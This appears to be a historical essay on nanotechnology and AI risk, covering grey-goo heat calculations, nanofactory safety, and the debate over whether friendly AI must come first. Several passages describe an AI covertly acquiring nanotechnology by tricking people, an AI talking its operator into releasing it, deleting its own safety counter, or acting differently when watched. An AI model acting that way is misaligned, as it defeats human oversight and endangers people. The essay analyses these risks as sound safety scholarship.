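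Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected to steps of this kind. They compared Joy's reasoning to counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They argued that many inventions separate a peptide that copies itself in a test tube from a species of robots, and that society can intervene at each one. In the 1950s, forecasters expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, arms treaties and the neighbours of damaged reactors helped to prevent it. When Brown and Duguid wrote, consumer boycotts were slowing genetically modified crops.

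This is a fair reply to a forecast about products that companies hope to sell. It is weaker against the small, secret group that Joy described, which does not depend on customers. Brown and Duguid also thought that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was nowhere near the language skills of a five-year-old, but language models have since made both judgements out of date.

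The nanotechnologists mostly attacked Joy's remedy. Freitas and Merkle argued that a complete ban would fail somewhere, and that the people who obeyed it would be the ones most likely to build defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who noted that Britain outlawed private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that Germany later fired missiles at Britain rather than the other way round. Joy's own precedent is also flawed, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept running a large secret bioweapons programme. By late 2003 Joy was saying that development of the technologies would not stop on its own and that responsible developers needed a head start.

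### How much warning heat would give

Freitas wrote his analysis of global ecophagy, his name for the grey goo scenario, in the same month as Joy's essay and partly in response to the debate around it. His conclusion that a slow runaway would take about 20 months rests on a calculation of how much heat the Earth can lose. The planet radiates

P = 4πR²εσT⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴ watts,

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10^17 watts. In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the two balance at 281 kelvins, or about 8°C.

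If the replicators warm the Earth's surface by 4°C, the surface radiates about 10^16 more watts, roughly a thousand times what humanity was generating in 2000. The replicators can't give off more heat than that without warming the surface further. Freitas estimated the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. Rearranging that mass at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases 5 × 10^23 joules. Releasing that much energy at 10^16 watts takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or between 19 and 20 months.

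Once replicators reach a ceiling on heat, each doubling also takes twice as long as the one before, because they have to process twice as much matter with the same power. Freitas calculated the effect for replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds and warm the Earth to no more than 27°C. They reach the ceiling when they make up 0.001 per cent of the living mass. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of less than half an hour.

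Defenders would have those 20 months only against replicators that work slowly enough to stay near the threshold of detection. A designer who didn't care about detection could let them work faster and give off more heat. By Freitas's figures, if the replicators heated the planet to the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days. The heat would be unmistakable, but defenders would have only weeks to respond.

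The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that molecular manufacturing could in theory waste as little as 0.1 megajoules a kilogram, and at that efficiency the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Freitas replied that nobody knew how to design such a machine, and that even after eons of evolution, plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. This is a reasonable argument about early replicators, but it makes the heat limit partly an engineering forecast, which is less secure than a law of physics.

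Readers found other gaps within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities, then raised several concerns. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message from the same discussion, pointed out that watching for unusual heat may not work if an attacker scatters the seeds widely before they start to grow. McCluskey objected that a replicator can destroy a forest without turning it into copies of itself. Killing the trees takes much less energy, so he thought destruction might spread ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests.

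Freitas had considered harder cases, including one he called grey dust, in which solar-powered replicators float in the air and build copies from its gases in about 46 minutes. If wind and distance did not slow them, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days, enough for existing instruments to detect, and cover the whole sky about three and a half hours later. The clean-up fleet he designed would need a million launch sites, each with 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots carrying fine nets, and would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. Defenders who waited for the sky to dim would be too late to keep it light, although growth would slow once the replicators began to shade one another. Detectors that could find the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final density would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours.

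The hardest case was a two-stage attack, in which the replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying and start killing. In the first stage the defenders have several advantages. They can prepare in advance, they don't have to reproduce while they fight, and a machine is easier to break than to build. In the second stage only the preparation remains fully effective. To catch the attackers early, Freitas imagined robots that visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. This would require about 10^21 robots, which would fit into 1,000 cubic metres and run on about 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large power stations.

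The grey dust case requires little cunning, but in the two-stage attack a human strategist has thought about how the defence works. Freitas's most comforting results are about the machines that such planning affects least. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on free-foraging artificial replicators, with an exemption for computer simulations, as well as infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface and a long-term research programme on defences.

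### From the assembler to the nanofactory

Joy took much of his picture of nanotechnology from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, but by 2000 Drexler had turned from swarms to factories, which he described in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the small Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for factories in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

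Their argument begins with the reason people wanted self-copying machines, which is that a single fabricator makes very little. A fabricator that places a million atoms a second handles about 3 × 10^13 atoms in a year, which weigh roughly 0.6 of a nanogram if they are about as heavy as carbon atoms. Phoenix (2003) noted in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that such a machine would need more than a billion years to build one gram.

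If each fabricator makes about a nanogram a year, a factory needs about a trillion of them to make a kilogram a year. Nobody could build that many one at a time. But if the first fabricator builds a second and both then build more, 40 doublings are enough, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. At Drexler's original figure of 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take about 11 hours.

The safe version of the technology uses the same exponential growth that makes grey goo frightening. Phoenix and Drexler distinguished the two by what the machines must get from outside. They called a system "autoproductive" if it can make another like itself when someone supplies the instructions and the prepared materials. A self-replicating machine, in the sense that worries people, can copy itself without being supplied with either. A workshop with a lathe is autoproductive because a machinist can use the lathe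 to cut the parts for another lathe, but the lathe can't spread uncontrollably because it can't copy itself without the machinist.

In a nanofactory the fabricators sit in fixed positions and pass their products along. The smallest machines make tiny blocks, and larger machines join these into bigger and bigger blocks until the object is finished. The desktop system in *Nanosystems* has ten such stages and a mass of about a kilogram. Freitas and Merkle calculate that if it could make all its own parts, it could produce a second system in about an hour. Even then, the factory would copy itself as a whole, and no single fabricator would need to be able to build another.

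The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five functions that a grey goo machine would have to fit into one tiny package. A nanofactory's fabricators have only one of them, fabrication.

| Function | What a runaway replicator needs | What a nanofactory has |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | A way to travel through the environment | Fabricators fixed in place |
| Shell | A thin barrier against chemicals and ultraviolet light | Fabricators that rely on the factory's casing |
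| Control | A complete blueprint of itself and a computer to read it | Instructions from outside the fabricators |
| Metabolism | Equipment to turn random natural chemicals into feedstock | Purified feedstock from a supplier |
| Fabrication | Tools to build with the feedstock | The same kind of tools |

A fault could turn a fabricator into grey goo only by adding four complicated systems that work together, and faults rarely add even one. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the press release for the paper, compares a part removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that if he could start again, he would describe a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer.

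The Center went further and claimed that molecular manufacturing poses absolutely no risk of creating grey goo by accident. This seems right for a nanofactory but too strong for nanotechnology as a whole. Freitas thought foraging replicators might come out of deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps with programs that evolve designs by variation and selection. If a researcher built one for study and let it escape, that would be an accident even though no nanofactory was involved.

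A simpler machine can also be better able to copy itself than a complex one. Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* compares a complex machine that makes standard blocks from raw feedstock with a simpler one that only fits ready-made blocks together. The simpler machine might have a tenth of the functions, but a designer could probably build it entirely out of blocks, which would let it copy itself. The complex machine would need perhaps a hundred times as much mechanism to do the same. Still, the simple machine can copy itself only as long as someone supplies the blocks. This supports Phoenix and Drexler's distinction, because the machine's dependence on supplied blocks keeps it safe whether or not it can copy itself.

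The nanofactory is also more efficient than the free-living replicator, and this matters as much for safety as any single precaution. Every copy of a free-living replicator has to contain its blueprint, a protective shell and machinery to process raw materials, none of which helps to make a product that anyone would buy. A manufacturer who wants to save money will therefore leave them out, even if no law or moral concern requires it. Drexler concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

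AI developers lack this advantage. Buyers pay for an AI system's ability to plan, adapt and find solutions that nobody programmed, and these abilities also make a badly aimed optimiser hard to stop. Removing them makes the product safer but less capable. Leaving them out may still work for narrow tasks, and Drexler himself would later try to design autonomy out of AI. But a company that left them out of a general-purpose system might lose customers to one that didn't, whereas the maker of nanofactories gains from the same restraint.

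### The deliberate builder

Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physical law permits runaway replicators, and wrote that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling one. But they thought other weapons were a larger danger. A nanofactory that makes cheap consumer goods could also make large numbers of advanced weapons, none of which would have to copy itself. Such weapons would be easier to build than grey goo and more attractive to armies, so the paper treats the problem as one of military competition and arms control.

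This changed the field's view of which devices needed watching. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, Merkle says that regulators should concentrate on self-replicating systems and that devices unable to replicate "pose no extraordinary problems". By 2004 Drexler was warning mainly about devices that cannot replicate. He now emphasised the danger that people would deliberately misuse the technology, and a safeguard built into a machine offers little protection against misuse by its owner.

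Some people might still want a replicator. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but it thought a blackmailer could threaten to use it, and it worried about hobbyists. It compared the risk to that of computer viruses. Skilled programmers write viruses and sometimes publish them, and less skilled people then release them, so one expert can supply many amateurs.

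Freitas and Merkle accepted that making safe machines doesn't stop anyone from making dangerous ones. They proposed regulating molecular machines as the law regulates explosives, with light rules for the equivalent of highway flares and a ban on the most dangerous kinds. Because criminals ignore bans, Freitas and Merkle also wanted monitoring, and defences in place before an attack. *Unbounding the Future* had advised readers to assume that somebody would eventually escape all regulation and build new weapons. It argued that regulation could only delay this while defences were prepared, through decades of peaceful development or "perhaps a few years of help from smart machines".

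In the 2004 argument, the main remaining protection against someone deliberately trying to build a free-living replicator is that designing one would be very difficult. That is a real obstacle for a hobbyist or a blackmailer, and probably for most governments, but it would be much smaller for anyone with an AI system that could do the engineering.

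## 2001 to 2014: AI-risk writers argue that AI must be solved first

While the nanotechnologists worried about people misusing their technology, writers on AI risk worried more about an AI system that could design molecular machines, because what the machines did would depend on the system's goals. They therefore argued that researchers should make AI safe before anyone developed nanotechnology.

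Yudkowsky set out an early version of this argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The paper came from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, however capable it becomes. The paper's opening pages include a sentence of praise from Drexler.

### Nanotechnology as an AI system's tool

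In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky treats intelligence as the power to optimise. An AI system with enough of this power might begin with only an internet connection and no robots or factories. It would then look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology fits this description because its basic operations are fast and because the machinery can copy itself using atoms, which are ready-made precise parts.

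Yudkowsky imagined one way an AI system might get nanotechnology. The system learns to predict how proteins fold, so it can design proteins with particular shapes. It orders them from commercial laboratories by email and pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions from outside, and this machine builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take a week, mostly spent waiting for deliveries. To a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, a week would be like 19,000 years.

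Yudkowsky offered this scenario only as one he had thought of himself, and he expected a cleverer planner to find a better way. The scenario is therefore hard to refute piece by piece. If laboratories screened their orders, for example, an optimiser would look for another route. He compared the optimiser to an intruder who gains full control of a computer system by combining several minor flaws.

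Drexler's 1986 replicator was dangerous because it multiplied. In Yudkowsky's scenario the machines still multiply, but the AI system decides what they build, and it has no reason to choose grey goo unless that serves its goal. It might harm people simply because it had another use for their atoms. The safeguards of 2004 don't help when the AI system gives the fabricators their instructions.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to solve protein folding, the scenario's first step, would be enough to obtain nanotechnology, apart from the time the laboratories took. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins. Nobody has built an assembler, though. The prediction was wrong because a molecular factory needs many different parts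 that work together, and knowing a protein's shape leaves most of that work undone. A much more capable system might still manage it.

### The argument about order

Yudkowsky believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but in 2001 he called this logically beside the point. He thought the two should be compared by asking how far success with one would reduce the danger from the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the same conclusion two years later. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Together, their arguments run as follows:

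1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks in any case.
2. A friendly superintelligence would greatly reduce the danger from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology would do nothing to make AI friendly, and its cheap computers would make unfriendly AI easier to build.
4. Therefore, friendly AI should come before nanotechnology.

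The argument for solving AI first depends on the assumption that someone will build superintelligence. If people could permanently avoid building it, they might prefer to face only the risks of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky thought human defenders would have poor odds against dangerous nanotechnology. Drexler had hoped that a responsible leader would build active shields before anyone built dangerous replicators. Yudkowsky replied that attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. A friendly superintelligence could supply the sophistication that human defenders lacked.

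He argued that more computing power lets less able researchers build AI, because they can replace insight with brute force, for instance by evolving programs through trial and error. Making AI friendly would still take as much insight as before. Nanotechnology might put more processing power on a desktop than all human brains have together. If computing became abundant enough, he thought, humanity might survive competition among ten leading AI projects but not among a hundred, since one that skipped the safety work would finish first.

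Computing power has driven much of the progress in AI since then, but it has also helped safety. Developers use it to train systems towards the behaviour they want, to test them, and to run other systems that monitor them. It may still help the builders of unsafe AI more, but the claim that it doesn't help safety at all now looks too strong.

A small group can also act on this argument. Yudkowsky distinguished between strategies that a few people can carry out, those that need a majority, and those that fail unless everyone cooperates. A small group needs only funding and talent to speed up a helpful technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a political movement, and giving it up completely, as Joy wanted, tends to require unanimity.

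Some arithmetic shows how strong the argument is and where it could break. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does when people must manage it alone. If a friendly AI removes the nanotechnology risk completely, the chances of surviving both are

AI first: 1 − a

nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − a).

Developing AI first gives the better chance for any *a* short of certain disaster, so the argument works even if AI is by far the more dangerous technology. But it assumes that the AI risk is the same in either order and that friendly AI removes the nanotechnology risk. The table uses invented figures, an AI risk of 50 per cent and a nanotechnology risk of 20 per cent, to show what happens when these assumptions change.

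| Assumption | Survival, AI first | Survival, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk is the same in either order | 50% | 40% |
| Nanotechnology's cheap computers raise the AI risk to 60% | 50% | 32% |
| Extra years of safety research lower the AI risk to 30% | 50% | 56% |
| AI does what its owner wants, and the nanotechnology risk stays at 20% | 40% | 40% |

With these figures, developing nanotechnology first is better if the delay brings the AI risk below 37.5 per cent. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk. He was more cautious in *Superintelligence* (2014). He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, for the same reason, but thought the order might matter more than the date. He also pointed out that arguments for haste depend on AI being equally risky whenever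 it arrives. If safety research makes it less risky over time, delay may be better. The best plan would then be to slow both technologies while that research continues, which would take far more cooperation than speeding one of them up.

### Two problems, with help in one direction

The AI-first claim depends on nanotechnology safety and AI safety being separate problems. They are, but a solution to AI safety would bring most of a solution to nanotechnology safety. A team that made a superintelligence friendly could ask it to design detectors and shields against replicators, though people would still have to build the shields and agree on where to put them. Perfecting the nanofactory would teach a team how to keep fabricators fixed in place and dependent on supplied feedstock, but none of that would help it choose an AI system's goals.

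Two safeguards in Yudkowsky's 2001 paper show why nanotechnology safety doesn't help with AI safety in return. He noted that it is fairly easy to check whether a replicator's designer has followed the Foresight Guidelines and encrypted its blueprint. But he saw no good way to enforce his own design for friendly AI, and he feared that a law would mandate whichever theory a committee found most plausible.

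Yudkowsky also proposed a counter, much like the one Drexler proposed for replicators. Every self-improving program would count the changes it made to itself. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and alert its programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements. If the total still reached 51,000, it would save its work and shut down. He thought this simple feature was worth having even in primitive systems.

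A replicator can't examine its counter, so redundancy is enough to protect the counter. A program that can rewrite its own code might find the counter, mistake it for a bug and delete it. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain level of ability, the counter would work only if the system understood the reason for it and agreed with it.

### The nanotechnologists' chapter

Chris Phoenix also wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Mike Treder, his colleague at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They too thought molecular manufacturing might cause a global catastrophe. But where Yudkowsky's chapter has AI producing nanotechnology, theirs has nanotechnology producing better computers, with AI as one of several dangers that might follow. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008) has a section on "radically enhanced intelligences" between those on destructive global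 government and environmental damage.

Phoenix and Treder worried mainly about a world in which factories are no longer scarce. They cited an estimate that a primitive nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product, roughly as much energy as refining aluminium takes. If nanofactories could also build solar collectors and plants to process feedstock, the world's manufacturing capacity might double in as little as a few days, though they called this figure speculative. They thought a briefcase of small robotic weapons might kill a large share of the people in a stadium.

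These dangers come from what people choose to make, so the remedies are political. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a conference abstract from the same year, Treder and Phoenix suggested that some form of international regulation might be necessary. Yudkowsky would have replied that regulation needs a majority, takes decades, and would not bind a hostile superintelligence.

Phoenix and Treder's discussion of weapons nevertheless supports him on one point. They expected most of the work in developing smart weapons to be software, because adding a motor to a design is much easier than controlling it in the real world. The speed of programming might therefore limit how fast new weapons appeared. An AI system that writes software weakens this limit, so even an account that starts from manufacturing depends heavily on AI.

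### Hanson's doubts

The order argument assumes that a single AI system could become powerful enough to control what everyone else does with nanotechnology. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it soon outmatches the rest of the world.

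Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not improved the minds of the people who used them, whereas an AI system could improve its own ability to make improvements.

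In a post called "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson applied similar reasoning to nanofactories. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on large machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and personal computers won. Hanson thought nanotechnology's supporters had learned this lesson too well and now expected all production to become local. In plants that process bulk materials, output tends to grow with volume and cost with surface area, so

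cost ∝ (output)^(2/3).

A plant with eight times the output costs only four times as much, which halves the cost of each unit. Nanotechnology might therefore lead to large, specialised factories that buy parts from each other. Hanson also doubted that anyone could automate manufacturing completely without advanced AI, since manufacturers often don't know exactly how their skilled workers achieve such quality.

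Hanson then pointed out that if manufacturing is less local, it is harder for an AI system to build what it needs in secret. Yudkowsky replied that it could invent cover stories, and that laboratories already ordered proteins by mail. Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson answered that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a week-old machine would have to know enough to turn some proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

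Ribosomes show that a very small manufacturing system can work without a global supply chain, but not that anyone, however intelligent, could design a new one in a week with hardly any experiments. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the timetable and weaker against the idea that an AI system would eventually build such a system. If the process took years, people would have more chances to notice it and intervene.

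Hanson also worried about how the argument would affect people who believed it. A group that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything has reason to work in secret and distrust its rivals, who will then do the same. He wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does. A race between such groups would make it harder to take the care that AI-first writers recommend.

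### If nanotechnology is impossible, or comes first

By 2013 some people who took AI risk seriously wanted to drop nanotechnology from the discussion. *For FAI*, a LessWrong forum post by someone with a background in materials science, compared building molecular machines to making Lego structures by shaking a bin while blindfolded. The writer thought an AI system could take control by more familiar means, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. A scenario that requires both superintelligence and nanotechnology is also less likely than one that requires only superintelligence.

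Commenters on the post disagreed about how much evidence living cells provide about designed molecular machines. One called life a wonderful example of self-assembling molecular machinery, but noted that cells build with a few dozen standard parts and tolerate many errors. Another answered that jets far outperform birds, so designed machines might outperform cells by as much.

If molecular nanotechnology is impossible, the question of which problem to solve first disappears, and the AI control problem remains. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that a superhuman intelligence probably wouldn't need nanotechnology to be enormously powerful. But without nanotechnology, such a system would depend for longer on factories and power stations that people run. Its operators would have more time to correct a mistake, so the argument for getting AI right on the first attempt would be somewhat weaker.

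Nanotechnology might instead arrive first. Yudkowsky accepted in his 2008 post "Total Nano Domination" that it could arrive gradually. A machine that makes 99 per cent of its own parts still needs the last expensive chip from someone else, so several countries might approach full self-replication together. Even a group with a week's lead would have to design and debug its weapons. He thought *Nanosystems* was properly cautious about everything except debugging, where Drexler assumed that a faulty component would fail immediately and without side effects.

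Yudkowsky saw more danger in what people would run on the new computers. If researchers running as software worked ten thousand times faster than people, a 50-minute lead would be worth almost a year of research. In reality, he expected someone to use the computers to build an unfriendly AI by brute force.

Nanotechnology would remain dangerous even after the world had survived its arrival. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between risks that come from a transition and risks that last as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. If nanotechnology carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of surviving a century would be about 37 per cent. That would be a reason to develop friendly AI quickly, even though the preferred order of AI before nanotechnology had already failed.

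Nanotechnology might also help with AI indirectly. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called it the most probable means of scanning a human brain neuron by neuron, and he thought humans with enhanced intelligence would find friendly AI easier to build. He didn't expect the enhancement to happen in time. Simulating a brain in detail takes far more processing power than the brain itself has, so someone would probably use that power to build AI before anyone had safely enhanced a human mind.

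### A safe AI system with a dangerous owner

Developing AI before nanotechnology loses its advantage if the AI does exactly what its owner wants and the owner wants weapons, as the last row of the table shows. This is true even if the AI leaves the nanotechnology risk as it was rather than increasing it. The case doesn't refute Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because neither would call such an AI friendly. Bostrom counted a superintelligence that served only its creators as one of the main ways the project could fail.

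Yudkowsky's friendly AI would refuse harmful requests. He imagined one that worked on defences against nanotechnology but wouldn't design nanotechnological weapons, and another that wouldn't target people with cigarette advertisements for the company that employed it. Refusal protects the public from a bad owner, but it could also obstruct a good owner trying to correct a mistake in the AI's values. The AI's makers would therefore have to decide whose corrections it should accept.

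That decision would carry enormous power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with molecular manufacturing to be able to disarm a nuclear state safely. A system that could stop everyone from misusing nanotechnology could probably also overrule any government. Spreading AI among many owners would avoid this concentration of power, but Yudkowsky argued that having mostly friendly systems is enough only if no single unfriendly one can cause a global catastrophe. If weapons tend to come before the defences against them, as he believed, one hostile owner with a nanofactory and an obedient AI system might be able to cause such a catastrophe.

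## 2017 to 2026: Joint defences, and the case for one research field

Yudkowsky argued against spreading AI among many owners because one hostile owner might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues argued for spreading it anyway, because they thought any AI system strong enough to take over the world would be a dictator, benevolent at best. They looked for defences that would work with nobody in charge, and proposed much the same ones for nanotechnology and AI, so their paper is the fullest statement of the claim that the two problems share a remedy.

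### Strong attacks and weaker ones

The paper starts from two arguments that one set of threats includes another. The first is that biotechnology uses only molecular machines like those that evolution found, while advanced nanotechnology could use those and many others. Nanotechnology could therefore deliver any attack that biotechnology can, and a defence that stops every nanotechnological attack also stops every biological one. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the authors mean AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, could exploit any software flaw that today's hackers can. The authors expected knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, after which only the rules that other computers enforce would limit what AGI did. Rules that hold against AGI would also hold against today's hackers.

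Both arguments assume that the defence stops an attack whatever its source. If a government instead guarded every nanofactory, it might prevent nanotechnological attacks, but someone with a DNA synthesiser could still make a virus. Likewise, if every AGI were well aligned, none would attack the power grid, but a human hacker could. Peterson and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they want monitoring that covers any small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, and computers that resist every kind of intruder.

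They planned for a skilled, deliberate attacker. Some attackers would be states preparing for war. Others would be amateurs using experts' work, as when less skilled attackers reused the elite malware Stuxnet once its workings became known. Planning for human attackers makes the two dangers look more alike than they are, because a human attacker searches for weaknesses whichever technology they use. In an accident, an AI system pursuing the wrong goal would still search for weaknesses, unlike an escaped replicator.

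### Computers that grant nothing by default

Anyone who takes over the computers that run an active shield also controls the shield. AI systems run on computers too, and can attack other computers. Defending against either nanotechnology or AI therefore requires secure computing, and the authors favoured capability-based security, a method from the 1960s.

On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a card game can read that person's letters and send them to a stranger. Under capability-based security, a program starts with no permissions. It can use a file, a camera or a network connection only if another program gives it a capability, which is like an unforgeable key to that one thing. A card game with capabilities for only the screen and its score file can't read the letters, even if its author wrote it to steal them.

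The restriction is attractive for AI safety because it doesn't depend on how clever the program is, whereas most safeguards weaken as an optimiser gets better at searching for ways around them. The paper's best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose security has a formal mathematical proof. If no sequence of requests can get a program past its permissions, then no sequence that a superintelligence thinks of can either. The same proof could protect the computer that runs a nanofactory. This safeguard does transfer between the two technologies, because in both cases it protects a computer.

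But a proof holds only for the machine it describes. The authors noted that the seL4 proof assumes the hardware works as specified, and that a chip maker could build in a hidden trap door. An AI system that can't escape through the verified software might try to persuade its operator to release it. In 2017 the authors found it implausible that people would be gullible enough to be talked into this, and suggested experiments to measure the risk.

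A more basic limit is that people grant some access on purpose. An AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory needs access to the laboratory. Capability-based security can keep the system out of the payroll, but it provides no way to tell whether a molecule the system makes is a medicine or the first part of the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario.

The authors saw adoption as the main obstacle, since most of the techniques had existed for decades. Their rule of thumb was that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it costs even 3 per cent more than an insecure alternative. The processor they thought could resist hidden trap doors would perform at least ten times worse than an ordinary chip. They hoped that secure systems would develop alongside insecure ones and eventually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They thought this had begun with cryptocurrencies,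 where thieves quickly ruin badly built systems.

One of their cryptocurrency examples tests, on a small scale, whether a system with nobody in charge can stay correctable. In 2016 hackers diverted about $60 million from the DAO, an organisation that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. The program had a bug, but Ethereum worked as designed. Ethereum's community then moved to a new version of the network in which the theft had not happened. So the system was correctable, as long as enough people agreed. But Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent, since a community that can undo a theft can also undo anything else. The owners of a shared active shield would face the same choice over a system that involves weapons.

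### Watchers that watch each other

Dangerous nanotechnology would be so small, and so easy to mistake for ordinary manufacturing, that someone would have to look for it almost everywhere. Peterson and colleagues considered three ways to do this. A government could watch everyone, which would invite abuse. Everyone could watch everyone else, including the government. This would limit abuse but destroy privacy. Or automatic monitors could watch everyone and reveal nothing to any human unless they detected something on an agreed list.

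Foresight Institute later based its multipolar active shields on the third option. The model is a bomb-sniffing dog, which alerts a guard to explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. Cryptography might let sensors do the same. Some methods let a computer analyse data without decrypting it, and others let it prove that it followed the agreed rules without revealing the data.

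The shield would be multipolar because no single party would control it. Different parties would own different parts, and each part would watch the others and the outside world. If one part attacked, the rest would combine to stop it. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the parties would deploy it at the same time.

Simultaneous deployment may be the hardest condition to meet. Whoever finished first could deploy alone and dominate the others. Each party would know its rivals could do this, so even one that wanted peace would have a reason to strike first. Neither Peterson and colleagues nor Foresight had a simple answer. Foresight also admitted to a great fear that the shield would itself become a permanent military takeover. The historical example it gave is discouraging. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that kept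 personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause, but the agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

Mutual watching also works better against violence than against spying. The other parts of the shield can detect a robot attacking someone, but not a part secretly leaking what it has seen, because the leak isn't visible from outside. With an open, common design, any mistake the public reviewers miss will also be in every part of the shield, so all the parts may fail together. Different designs would help, but then each party would have to trust software it didn't choose.

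False alarms would matter as much as missed attacks, because the shield acts by force. If it checked a billion home nanofactories once a day and wrongly raised the alarm in one check out of a million, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, each of which might send armed machines to somebody's house. These figures are invented, but the error rate is far lower than most medical tests achieve.

### Watching matter and watching software

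Even a perfect joint defence wouldn't show that the two dangers have the same cause. A sprinkler puts out fires caused by arson or bad wiring, but a city still needs detectives to catch arsonists and electricians to fix the wiring.

The defences also diverge beyond secure computing. Foresight considers it lucky that robots, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology have physical parts that a sensor can observe, unlike cyber threats and AI. A replicator needs raw materials and gives off heat, whereas a stolen AI system can sit encrypted on a disk, where it looks like random data. Inspectors who decrypt it find billions of numbers and can't tell from them how the system will behave, so they have to watch it run. A capable system may behave differently if it can tell it is being watched.

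Peterson and colleagues would probably reply that they never claimed a common cause, and that their defence doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside an AI system. The system affects the world by making requests of people and other programs, which can refuse. The paper also lists six ways to make an agent act as its employer wants: choose it carefully, inspect it, limit what it may do, explain the request well, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others, and the paper applies all six to both people and programs. Peterson and colleagues might add that AI is partly visible, since training a leading system takes a lot of chips and electricity.

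The point about chips is true of training, but a trained system needs much less hardware to run. The point about requests is stronger, but it depends on secure computers at the receiving end, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several real companies' systems during tests. The claim that the two dangers share a remedy therefore seems right about secure computing, though this is a larger part of the defence against AI than of the defence against replicators. The claim is much weaker for detection, because a method that finds one danger may be useless against the other.

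### Adding up nanotechnology's effects

Whether the same people should study both dangers depends partly on how much of nanotechnology's importance comes from its effect on AI. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to judge whether atomically precise manufacturing would do more good than harm overall. They wrote its total value as a sum,

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X,

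with one term for each of the six areas in the table below, in the same order, and X for anything they had missed. They thought the terms too uncertain to put numbers on, so they estimated only the direction and rough size of each.

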